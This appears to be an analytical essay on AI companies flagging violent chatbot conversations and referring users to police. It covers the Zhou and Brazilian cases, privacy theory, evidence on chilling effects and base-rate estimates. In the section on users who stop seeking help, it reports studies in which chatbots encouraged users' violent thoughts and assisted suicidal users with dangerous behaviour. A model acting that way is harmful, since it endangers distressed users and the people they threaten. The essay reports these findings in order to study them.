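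On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries or agencies were involved, how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many concerned threats to a specific person. OpenAI also gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

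OpenAI made more than two referrals a day during the quarter. If ChatGPT has roughly a billion users, the company reported about one in five million of them, so it is clearly not passing on everything its software flags.

The number of referrals also limits how many planners they can reach. At the same pace, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year. In the earlier example, with 1,000 planners a year among a billion users, those referrals could reach at most 80% of planners if every referral were correct, and 40% if half were. If there were 10,000 planners, they could reach at most 8%. A small number of referrals can have high precision or high recall, but it is hard to have both unless planners are very rare.

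Referrals also seem to outnumber emergency requests from the authorities. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data between January and June 2026, or about 14 a quarter. The periods differ, but a gap that large suggests that OpenAI usually makes the first contact when a user appears dangerous.

### Darren Zhou and the FBI

The best-documented referral concerns Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs in West Palm Beach, Florida. In March 2026, he began writing to ChatGPT about his ex-girlfriend, who had ended their six-month relationship, and he soon wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. Lopez reports that he described waiting in the car park of her gym with flowers and, if she turned him down, shooting her and then himself.

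OpenAI's software flagged Zhou's conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI. According to 虎嗅网, the FBI passed two months of his messages to the Palm Beach County sheriff about six days before deputies arrested him on 29 May. In *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, Berrien writes that the deputy who read the messages thought they showed rehearsal and planning and were more than "vague emotional outbursts".

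The police then went to check that the woman was safe, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). She was 21, and had broken up with Zhou by phone because she feared how he would react in person. He had kept contacting her from app-generated numbers even though she repeatedly blocked him. She had saved many of the messages, and detectives matched them to what he had told ChatGPT. She had never reported him. She told investigators she was afraid but had hoped he would not go further, and that she still had feelings for him.

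On 13 August Zhou pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a two-way communication device. He had faced up to 25 years in prison. The woman approved a plea deal under which the judge withheld adjudication, sparing Zhou a formal felony conviction, and sentenced him to eight years of probation. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor for the first two years, complete a programme for abusive partners, and stay away from weapons and from the woman, according to *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026).

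It is disputed whether Zhou could have carried out the plan. Lopez writes that he sent the woman pictures of a rifle, a pistol, a shotgun, zip ties and latex gloves. Zhou's lawyer said that he owned no guns, was not a violent person and had been going through a mental health episode. A defence lawyer would be expected to say this, but Colton, who worked from court records, also refers only to weapons that Zhou "claimed to have purchased", and none of the three charges was for possessing a weapon.

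### The Brazilian farmer and the woman in Florida

OpenAI's second example is less settled. Brazilian authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo state of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

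Lopez calls the arrest timely and describes the farmer as a man who was planning to kill his son to avoid child support payments. In doing so, Lopez treats the accusation as established. The referral may have saved a child if the farmer meant what he typed, but if he didn't, he lost contact with his son and nearly two months of his freedom because of it.

His lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The same was true in Zhou's case. The replies might show that the user was writing a story, or that the chatbot had suggested a detail that later looked like planning. They could just as easily make the user look worse. An officer who sees only the user's messages lacks much of the context that is supposed to make chats better evidence than phone records.

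The charge against the Florida woman whom Anthropic reported was making written threats, so her case establishes, at most, what she wrote.

### Whether the referrals prevented attacks

We can't assume that each of these arrests prevented an attack. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database run by an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, concludes that the Zhou referral "plausibly prevented harm". "Plausibly" is about right, but it is still very uncertain whether the referral prevented any harm.

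The referral prevented a killing only if Zhou was going to attempt one and the arrest stopped him. His guilty plea establishes neither, since a prosecutor can prove that a man made a written threat without proving that he would have carried it out. Zhou might have carried his out, because he was already stalking the woman, knew where she went, and kept adding detail. His clean record and the doubt about the guns suggest that he might not have. The absence of a killing since then doesn't help settle the question, because one would expect it whether the police stopped him or he was never going to attempt one.

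There is much better evidence for the more modest claim that a referral can help someone who is already being threatened. Zhou was terrorising a woman who was too conflicted to report him, and the referral led the police to arrest him. That was a benefit even if he would never have fired a shot. Calculations about rare attackers leave this benefit out, and stalking and threats against former partners are far more common than mass shootings.

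The Zhou case was also unusually easy to check, because the woman had many messages on her phone that confirmed the evidence in the logs. If Zhou had written only to ChatGPT and never contacted her, the deputies would have had only the horrifying text and his insistence that he did not mean it. Police would be in the same position with a planner careful enough not to warn his victim or with someone who was only fantasising.

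Telling the police also does not guarantee that they will stop an attack. 虎嗅网 compares the Zhou case with that of Tatiana Tarasoff, whose killing led California's Supreme Court to rule that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients threaten. In that case, which people usually cite in favour of warning, the therapist had told the police about his patient but had not warned Tarasoff herself, and the patient killed her. The police in Tumbler Ridge also already knew the future attacker.

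Published successes are a poor sample of all referrals. An arrest produces court records and headlines, while a police visit that ends with an apology usually produces neither. In August, 凤凰网, relaying USA Today, described police reports initiated by OpenAI as uncommon, although the company made more than two a day that quarter. Even if 95% of those referrals had been mistaken, the remaining ten or so would have been enough for regular news stories about successes. Successes can also go unreported, such as when an officer talks a young man out of an attack and nobody files charges.

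OpenAI claimed that its third-quarter referrals disrupted plots, but it cited no published case that seems to come from that quarter. Its announcement linked to two reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, which is apparently Zhou's. OpenAI reported Zhou in May. The farmer's 54 days in custody ended on 13 August, so they must have begun around 20 June.

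### The promised Community Safety Report

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will describe how the company trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data" on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI has not said which figures it will publish, and it has not committed to breaking down referrals by country or giving the number of bans.

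Information about what happened after each referral would be much more useful than a bigger total: how many people the police could not find, how many they judged harmless, how many had a weapon or had made preparations, and how many faced charges. OpenAI may not know, since police forces have no general obligation to tell a company how a case ended. It could at least report how often it asked and how often the police answered. The company already publishes half-yearly counts of its reports on child sexual abuse material (126,597 in the first half of 2026), so regular counting is feasible.

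Even knowing what every referred user went on to do would not show how many attacks the referrals prevented, because nobody can observe what those users would have done without a referral. The best available comparison is probably with similar users whom OpenAI did not report. Such users exist because OpenAI's old criteria excluded people it would refer today, including the Tumbler Ridge user. If OpenAI counted the others who meet the new criteria, and police could establish how many of them later hurt someone, this would give a rough estimate of how often such users attack when nobody reports them.

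## The argument that monitoring does harm even when flags are right

A full record of what happened after every referral would still leave out the users whom OpenAI never flags. To find the few people planning violence, a company has to scan everybody's conversations. Critics concerned with civil liberties argue that this harms people who are never flagged, because some of them will stop writing about things they had told nobody else. This is a **chilling effect**, in which people hold back lawful speech, reading or help-seeking because they believe someone is watching.

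The objection would still partly apply to a detector that never made a mistake. Harmless users would avoid a visit from the police, but the company would still be searching their private conversations. Users would also have to believe the detector was that accurate before they felt free to write.

### What people tell chatbots

Many people use chatbots as a diary or a counsellor. In DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a third of users said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy software, so it has an interest in such results, but academic studies report similar findings. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), which covers people who turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, 33% feared judgement from the people they might have talked to, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), which includes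 a survey of 202 people with recent mental health problems, found that they most often chose AI because of the downsides they expected from telling a person, and less often because care was unavailable.

These users went to a chatbot because no person would hear them. If software flags what they write, a person reads it after all.

Many users also know little about what happens to their conversations. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), 7 of 21 people interviewed about using chatbots for their mental health wrongly believed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected what they wrote, and 17 had only a vague idea of how companies store and use it. CyberInsider reports that only 25% of respondents to the DuckDuckGo survey knew that courts or police could subpoena chatbot records. People also read conversations for reasons other than finding threats.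 Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors who read users' prompts to improve ChatGPT's answers. The contractors do not see usernames, but they can still see sensitive details.

The record of a flag can also remain after a reviewer has dismissed it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the software's safety scores for seven.

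People cannot agree to monitoring they have never heard of, which strengthens the objection, but their ignorance also weakens it because the monitoring cannot make them hold back what they say.

### Contextual integrity

The most useful theory for critics of referrals is **contextual integrity**, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. People always share information in some setting, and each setting has norms about where the information may go next. Passing information on violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting it came from, whether or not the information was secret. For example, a doctor respects those norms by telling a specialist about a patient's drinking but breaks them by telling the patient's employer.

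Nissenbaum describes an information flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty). Changing any of these five elements creates a new flow that needs its own justification. A chatbot user is usually both sender and subject, but the people the user writes about are subjects too. Darren Zhou's ex-girlfriend had a stake in what happened to his messages, so the theory does not automatically favour the user.

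Cheon and colleagues apply the theory to referrals by splitting the process into five stages. The user writes to the chatbot to get an answer, software scans the text for danger, a staff member reads it, the police receive it, and prosecutors may use it to punish the user. The paper compares each stage with the original conversation rather than with the previous stage, because small changes can add up to a use far from the conversation's original purpose.

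The theory is hard to apply to anything new, since it judges flows of information by established norms and chatbot conversations have hardly any. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge this and choose as their baseline that a company should use conversations only to respond to the user and must justify any other use. They say this is a moral choice, not a norm they observed among users. The choice matters, because someone who started from the view that companies must stop people from using their products to plan killings would instead require a justification for not monitoring. Even with their baseline, Cheon and colleagues accept scanning and human review if the company discloses the scope and standards. They reserve their strict conditions for passing conversations to the state.

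### Eight conditions for a referral

Cheon and colleagues based those strict conditions on settings that resemble chatbot conversations in some respect: confidential counselling, online posts, and private messages such as email. They relied mainly on three sets of American rules about breaking confidentiality to prevent harm, namely HIPAA, the emergency exceptions in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three allow disclosure only for serious harm, so the paper requires serious harm too. Only the California rules require an identifiable victim, so the paper normally requires one, subject to its narrow exception for concrete preparations.

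| Condition for a referral | Strength | What the six companies' documents state |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Imminent harm | Normally required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Identifiable target | Normally required | No company requires it |
| A person decides, on facts in the conversation, and the company publishes which facts count | Required | Only OpenAI states that people decide; no company publishes the facts |
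| Police receive only risks to others, not self-harm | Recommended | Only OpenAI limits referrals in this way |
| The company specifies what it sends and sends only what is necessary | Required | Only Microsoft states both the types of data and a limit |
| Separate control over using the conversation to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | Not a matter for companies |
| Notice of the rules in advance | Required | Only OpenAI describes both its criteria and its procedure |
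| Notice to the user after the danger has passed | Recommended | No company promises it |

The last two rows are a single condition in the paper. Five of the six companies have a principle of notifying users when a government requests their data, but none extends it to reports the company makes on its own initiative, so a user might never learn about a referral.

The findings for OpenAI and Microsoft depend on whether a narrow safety notice or question-and-answer page overrides the company's broad privacy policy. Cheon and colleagues decided that it does. If the privacy policy prevails instead, no company limits referrals to threats to life. The three evaluators, who all co-wrote the paper, had at first read the documents that way. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 final judgements. They concede that this agreement shows they applied their guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines are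 sound.

Most of the recommendations follow from the table. Companies should state their conditions exactly, say which document governs, send the police relevant excerpts instead of whole conversations, and tell the user afterwards unless this would increase the danger or obstruct an investigation. But sending only excerpts could worsen the lack of context that the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained about.

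Cheon and colleagues propose that legislators require a separate review by a judge before prosecutors can use a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. Prosecutors could still use it as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules. The idea comes from a US law that restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients.

This might matter in the case of the Florida woman whom Anthropic reported. She was charged with making written threats, so the text that justified checking on her was also the alleged crime. Some threat laws assume that another person received the threat or could have seen it, and it is unclear whether something typed only to a chatbot meets that test. According to a headline that Cheon and colleagues cite, she said she had used Claude as a diary. Under their proposal, the judge could ask whether she had done anything beyond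 writing.

This proposal would keep most of the safety benefit of referrals, since the police could still visit, warn a potential victim or look for a weapon. It would probably have made little difference to Zhou, who had also stalked his ex-girlfriend and sent her messages. It would mainly protect people who wrote something alarming to an AI and did nothing else.

### The comparison with therapists

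Counsellors also break confidentiality, which gives supporters of referrals a good answer to anyone who compares a chatbot with a counsellor. In California, the duty to protect that came from the 1976 Tarasoff ruling now applies when a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by A. Lior to give AI companies a narrow duty modelled on this one. Giansante also wants enforceable reporting obligations, and points out that banks must report suspicious transactions and health professionals must report patients they believe to be dangerous. She argues that no institution should set its own reporting standards when public safety is at risk.

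Even the most protected conversations in ordinary life have an exception for serious threats, so critics cannot rule out all referrals by comparing AI conversations to them.

A therapist knows the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and can respond with more frequent sessions or a change of treatment. A reviewer at OpenAI reads a stranger's transcript without these advantages. A therapist who worries too easily also raises few false alarms, because they have only dozens of patients, whereas the software screens hundreds of millions of people. Banks are closer in scale, but bank transfers don't record what customers are afraid of.

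More importantly, therapists have a professional duty of confidentiality, and the Tarasoff duty is an exception to it. AI companies have no such duty of confidentiality, so a law that gave them only a Tarasoff duty would leave users' other conversations without that protection. If legislators take therapists as their model, they should probably impose both duties.

### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

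Most of the evidence on whether monitoring makes people hold back concerns one event. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The surveillance was already under way, so researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after the public learned about it.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined how often people read 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose them from a list of terrorism-related keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. To check that the topics were sensitive, he asked 415 people recruited online how likely they were to avoid each one if they knew the government was watching. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney took this as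 a sign of concern, although it is below the scale's midpoint.

He then fitted a line to the monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, allowing it to break in June 2013:

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × (1 after June 2013, 0 before) + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error

Here β₁ is the trend before the disclosures, β₂ is the jump or drop when they appeared, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. A chilling effect should make β₂ negative, and a lasting one should make β₃ negative too.

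The model showed an immediate drop of about 995,000 views a month, or more than 30%. The article on Hamas distorted the data because its readership had surged during two wars in Gaza. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%. In the remaining data, monthly views had been rising by about 41,000 each month before the drop and fell by about 26,000 each month after it.

Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% that June, so a chilling effect could account for about 10 percentage points of the drop. Penney also compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles about security agencies. In one version, the sensitive articles fell by 26% and the others by 19%, a gap of only 7 points. In other versions, the comparison articles showed no reliable fall, which supports Penney's interpretation.

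*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, praised Penney's care but noted that his data on the sensitive articles covered only desktop computers, while his figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all devices. Readers were gradually moving to phones, which could account for some of the later decline in views of the sensitive articles but is unlikely to have caused a sudden drop in one month.

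The most detailed criticism came from Alan Salzberg, a statistician working for the US government. Wikipedia's parent organisation had sued the NSA, and Penney had submitted his findings as evidence in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018). Salzberg replied in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) that views of the 48 articles had peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the first disclosure. He suggested the Boston Marathon bombing that April as one possible reason for the peak. He also showed that trends in views differed greatly between individual articles, that the comparison articles had followed a different trend before June, and that data up to 2018 showed no long-term decline, even after he corrected for readers on phones.

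Salzberg was a paid expert for one side and did not offer a better model of his own. But his point about timing is serious, because a surge of interest in terrorism just before June would pull Penney's first line upwards and make the drop look larger than it was. The later data are also strong evidence against a permanent effect. A temporary chilling effect of several per cent is still plausible, but the Wikipedia data alone cannot separate it from fading interest in the bombing.

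### Searches, surveys and a Facebook experiment

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Marthews and Tucker studied the same event through Google searches. They asked people to rate how much trouble or embarrassment each of 282 search terms might cause them, then tracked those terms in eleven countries. According to Vice, an early version of the study found that searches for terms that might cause trouble with the government fell by about 2.2 percentage points. Penney cites a fall of 5% from a later version.

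StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) calls the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration, but accepts that there was a small, definite change. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that the dip lasted only a few months. Google releases less information about its traffic than Wikipedia does, so outsiders have fewer ways to check the result.

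Americans cut back on searches that might interest the government but not on personally sensitive ones such as "escorts", according to Priceonomics. If chatbot users behave similarly, they may keep confiding about loneliness and grief and hold back mainly about violence.

Elizabeth Stoycheff tested whether surveillance affects what people are willing to say as well as what they read. She showed 255 participants a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq. Elektor Magazine's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that people who considered surveillance justified spoke up more when they thought most others agreed with them and less when they thought they were in the minority. The pattern was weaker among people who merely tolerated surveillance. People who support monitoring may therefore still censor themselves. However,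 the post was fictional and political, and nobody in the experiment was looking for help.

Survey results are mixed. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 25% of Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat, and 17% said they had changed how they used search engines. People can easily overstate such changes. *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, in Pacific Standard, describes a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed the government was monitoring Muslims' internet activity, but 89.1% said they had changed nothing online. This is some evidence against a chilling effect, because Muslim Americans had more reason than most to worry. The Brennan Center, which campaigns on civil liberties, however, lists them among the groups that made substantial changes, along with journalists, lawyers and writers.

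Dramatic news about surveillance probably makes a small share of people more careful for a while, but the evidence that they stay careful is weak.

### Few studies of self-censorship with chatbots

Researchers have published few studies of self-censorship with chatbots, and none of those discussed below tested whether people write less about violence once they know the company may report them, which is the question that matters most for referrals. Cheon and colleagues based their warning about chilling effects on the Snowden research and left the question of whether knowing about referrals discourages people from seeking help to future surveys. An essay in Tech Policy Press predicts that users who believe someone is recording them will become less honest with AI, but does not measure this.

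The most closely related studies suggest that other influences can outweigh privacy concerns. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) tested nine kinds of privacy and security controls found in an audit of 87 chatbots. Users recognised that an extra login step protected them, but the step made them less willing to confide because it got in the way when they felt vulnerable. Its scenarios covered anxiety, depression and tension with other people, but not violent thoughts.

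OpenAI could do much better with the data it already has. News of the Tumbler Ridge account broke in February 2026, as news of the NSA programmes did in June 2013. The company could count how often users mentioned violent feelings before and after, and compare the change with that for topics that carry no risk of a referral. The comparison would have some of the problems Salzberg found in Penney's work, because a mass shooting also makes people talk about violence.

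Even a small effect would involve many people. Suppose that 2% of a billion users would tell a chatbot about violent thoughts, and that 5% of those keep quiet because of monitoring. That is a million people, a thousand times the number of planners in the earlier example. Most of them would lose very little by not mentioning a passing fantasy. The harm is serious only if a fair number of them would have received help they could not get elsewhere.

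### Users with violent thoughts who stop seeking help

The people most likely to need that help also have the most to fear from a reviewer. Someone frightened by his own thoughts of killing a colleague cannot be sure that a stranger will recognize his fear. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Richards and colleagues in which fear of coercive intervention could lead suicidal patients to hide their thoughts from clinicians. It seems reasonable to expect people to hide violent thoughts too, since revealing them can lead to arrest as well as hospitalization.

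If he keeps quiet, the chatbot cannot urge him to see a doctor or keep away from the colleague. The company also loses its chance to notice if he gets worse.

How much he loses depends on how the chatbot would have responded, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes 82 messages in which users discussed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged the user in 33.3%, though the paper also gives 17% for encouraging or facilitating violence. These messages come from delusional conversations, so they are a poor guide to the responses ordinary users get. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, people across the sample reported benefits from chatbots, but those who had considered suicide in the past year reported more harm, including chatbots that assisted with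 dangerous behaviour.

The argument about lost help therefore depends on how much chatbots help angry users. It would be stronger if companies trained their chatbots to calm such a user and direct him to a person who can do more.

Self-censorship can also make a detector look better. The software in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 1,000,000 harmless users. If 30% of them stopped writing about violence and only 10% of the flagged planners did, false flags would fall to 700,000 and true flags from 900 to 810. Precision would rise from 0.09% to about 0.12%. A company that tracked only precision would count this as an improvement, even though 300,000 harmless people had stopped writing about violence.

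### Planners who move to unmonitored models

Someone who is planning an attack and knows that OpenAI scans conversations can instead download a language model and run it on a suitable computer at home, where no company sees the conversation. That model may be weaker, but many questions about an attack do not require a strong one.

Suppose half of the 1,000 planners in the example do this. The software still flags 90% of those who stay, or 450 people, but it finds only 45% of all planners. The harmless users have no reason to move, so the million or so false flags remain and precision falls by half, to about 0.045%. The company might not notice, because it would still get 90% if it measured recall on the conversations it held.

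The known cases suggest that many dangerous people do not take even simple precautions. The Tumbler Ridge user went back to ChatGPT after her ban. Zhou began writing about his ex-girlfriend in March 2026, weeks after newspapers around the world had reported that OpenAI flagged violent conversations. The woman in Florida wrote to Claude six months after Zhou began.

These cases are a biased sample, however, because they exclude planners who switched to a private model. They show that monitoring can still catch careless and distressed people, who may well be the majority. They provide little evidence about whether it would catch someone who spends a year preparing a massacre, the person supporters of scanning most want to find.

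### Deterrence and published rules

Supporters can answer that monitoring does some good if it drives a planner away from a capable chatbot. This reply relies on the same psychology as the chilling effect on innocent people. Critics who believe that news of surveillance kept Wikipedia readers away from articles about dirty bombs should expect it to keep some planners from asking a chatbot about these weapons.

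Someone who stops telling a chatbot about a planned attack may still be planning it, though. Deterrence would matter most for people who need the chatbot's help, for example to choose a target or understand an unfamiliar weapon. It would do little to stop a man who already owns a gun and knows where his former partner works. It might even do harm in his case, because his messages could have been the only warning anyone received.

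Supporters also argue that users would accept monitoring under narrow, published rules. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. In its survey experiment with 300 American ChatGPT users, people's views on sharing chatbot data depended mainly on conditions such as consent and anonymity, and much less on whether the conversation was about work, health or relationships. This fits Nissenbaum's theory, in which the same flow of information can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on its transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it is shared.

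But a referral cannot be anonymous, since the police need to know whom to visit, and a user who has described a planned killing is unlikely to consent to being referred. A company can explain the rules beforehand, which is the closest it can come to getting consent. Cheon and colleagues think that publishing the criteria could reduce chilling effects, because users could see that a burst of anger with no target or preparation would not be reported to the police. Nobody has tested this with chatbot users, and some might find knowing the rules more alarming than not knowing them.

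Publishing the rules would also inform people planning violence. Cheon and colleagues propose that companies disclose the facts that lead to a referral, such as a target, a weapon or a date, but not how the software detects them. A planner could then avoid a referral by leaving those facts out, although he would get less useful answers about his plan. This drawback seems small compared with the benefit of letting everyone else know what could get them referred.

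Few people will look for the criteria in a privacy policy, especially if they think a medical privacy law already protects them. A short notice in the chat, shown when a user first mentions hurting someone and listing other places to get help, would reach the people who need it when they need it. But a frightened user is also most likely to close the window at that moment, so a company should test the notice on a small group first.

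## What counts as a correct flag, and how common the target is

Whether flagging that frightened user is a mistake depends on whom the company is looking for. Suppose he writes several nights in a row that he cannot stop imagining shooting his colleagues, asks how to make the thoughts go away, and never hurts anyone. The flag is a false positive if the company is looking for people who will carry out a mass shooting, but correct if it is looking for people who need urgent help before they become violent.

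Much of the disagreement about scanning comes from people counting different things. Schneier, Jonas and Harper counted terrorists. OpenAI's best-documented success involved a man who pleaded guilty to stalking and making threats. Critics of monitoring worry mainly about distressed people who will never attack anyone.

Suppose a company refers 200 users to the police. One would have carried out a mass attack, 20 are planning serious violence, 120 have made a criminal threat and 160 are in a violent crisis, with some users in more than one group. The precision of the referrals is 0.5%, 10%, 60% or 80%, depending on which group counts as the target, so a sceptic and a supporter could each quote an accurate figure and reach opposite conclusions.

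### Five targets

A company could be searching for any of these people:

- A future mass attacker will attack a group of people within some stated period.
- A planner is working out an act of serious violence against anyone, including a single former partner, and may or may not go through with it.
- A threat-maker has committed the crime of threatening somebody.
- A person in a violent crisis has thoughts of hurting others that are intense enough to need urgent help, even if he has decided nothing.
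- A rule-breaker has used the chatbot in a way that the company's usage rules forbid.

The next table applies these definitions to the imagined user and to two real ones.

| Target | Frightened user | Darren Zhou | Tumbler Ridge user in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future mass attacker | No | No sign of it | Yes |
| Planner | No | Disputed | Perhaps not yet |
| Threat-maker | No | Yes | Not established |
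| In a violent crisis | Yes | Probably | Possibly |
| Rule-breaker | Depends on the rules | Yes | Yes |

So OpenAI may have been right that the Tumbler Ridge user was not planning an attack in June 2025 and still missed a future mass attacker.

By May, Zhou was also threatening his ex-girlfriend's family, according to 凤凰网. Most definitions of a mass public attack would exclude even a plan to kill several relatives at home, so counting only mass public attacks would leave out the kind of case where referrals have the best record.

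### Estimates for ChatGPT

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). The estimates below use that number and treat each user as one person. They are rough, and for people planning violence, the high estimate is about 300 times the low one.

| Target | Period | Share of users | Users out of 1.2 billion | Weakest assumption |
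|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future mass attacker | A year | 1 in 60 million to 1 in 7 million | 20 to 180 | How often people outside the US carry out such attacks |
| Planner | A year | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 3,400 | 1,200 to 350,000 | How many people plan violence and never carry it out |
| Threat-maker | A year | 1 in 31,000 to 1 in 310 | 39,000 to 3.9 million | How adults compare with schoolchildren |
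| In a violent crisis | A week | 1 in 67,000 to 1 in 670 | 18,000 to 1.8 million | How violent crises compare with suicidal ones |
| Rule-breaker | – | No usable data | – | – |

The earlier worked example used an assumed rate of one planner per million users. That rate is at the bottom of the range for planners, but roughly 7 to 60 times too high for people who go on to commit mass attacks.

**Mass attackers.** The best counts are American. *Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 shootings in 2025, each by a man acting alone. It counts shootings in public or populated places with several victims, whom the attacker chose at random or for their symbolic value, and excludes gang violence and terrorism.

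The FBI counts "active shooter" incidents, in which someone uses or tries to use a gun to kill or harm people. It found 34 in 2025, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026), a summary by a security network for water utilities. The count varies a lot from year to year. The FBI counted 50 incidents in 2022 and 48 in 2023, and its *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States in 2024* (2025) covers 24.

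People also disagree about which attacks meet a definition. In *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*, Riedman, who runs a database of school shootings, counts eight attacks at American schools below college level in 2025 under the FBI's own definition. The FBI lists two, plus two on college campuses. One reason for the difference is that the FBI did not classify a shooting during a morning service at a Catholic school in Minneapolis as a school attack. Riedman lists three others that the FBI left out altogether.

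Between 20 and 50 attackers a year in a population of about 340 million is a rate of between 1 in 17 million and 1 in 7 million. At those rates, about 70 to 180 ChatGPT users would become attackers each year. But the United States probably has more of these shootings per person than most countries. If a fifth of users are American and the others attack at a tenth of the American rate, the low estimate falls to about 20. Counting only shootings, however, also lowers the estimates. Schildkraut and colleagues include the 2025 New Year's attack in New Orleans, for example, but their casualty count leaves out the 14 people the attacker killed with his vehicle.

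Some of these attackers would have left nothing for software to find. WaterISAC reports that nearly 68% of the FBI's 2025 incidents involved planning and preparation, which suggests about 23 of the 34.

Homicide figures are a better starting point for estimating how many people plan violence, because most planned killings have one victim. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that about 5.8 people per 100,000 worldwide died by homicide in 2021. In much of western Europe the rate is closer to 1.

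The low estimate is one planner per million users. It assumes a homicide rate of 1 per 100,000, one killer per victim, and that 10% of killers plan the killing. The high estimate is 29 planners per 100,000 users. It uses the worldwide homicide rate and assumes that half of killers plan, and that for each of them nine other people plan serious violence but fail, give up or only injure someone. The nine is a guess, because people who plan a killing and then drop the idea rarely appear in any record, and it affects the result more than any other assumption.

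**Threat-makers.** In the 35 schools that Cornell and colleagues studied, staff treated about 56 threats in a year as serious. If the schools had around 500 pupils each, that is one serious threat a year for every 310 pupils. Adults probably threaten people less often, and a rate one hundredth as high would be one serious threat a year for every 31,000 adults. A serious threat is not always a crime, and these children were threatening people they knew. The number of threat-makers could also be many times larger if courts count messages typed only to a chatbot.

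**People in a violent crisis.** OpenAI has published figures for other kinds of crisis. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put these shares at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week when ChatGPT had 800 million users. With 1.2 billion users, the same shares give 1.8 million and 840,000. Users who show signs of suicidal planning in one week therefore outnumber a year's future mass attackers by at least 10,000 to 1.

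The estimate for violent crises assumes that they are at least 1% as common as suicidal crises and at most equally common. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* provides a little evidence for the high end of that range. In its logs, users voiced violent thoughts about others in 82 messages and suicidal thoughts in 69. The ratio may be quite different for users without delusions. The two kinds of crisis can also overlap. One participant came to believe that they had to kill OpenAI employees, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

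The definition of a crisis also has to be strict. If a company's users resemble the undergraduates Kenrick and Sheets surveyed, it would find hundreds of millions of cases by counting every passing thought of killing someone.

OpenAI's percentages could be far from the true values. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change the estimates a lot when the events are this rare, and it gives no error rates. If software wrongly marked 0.07% of healthy users as possibly psychotic or manic, it would report 0.07% even if nobody had either condition.

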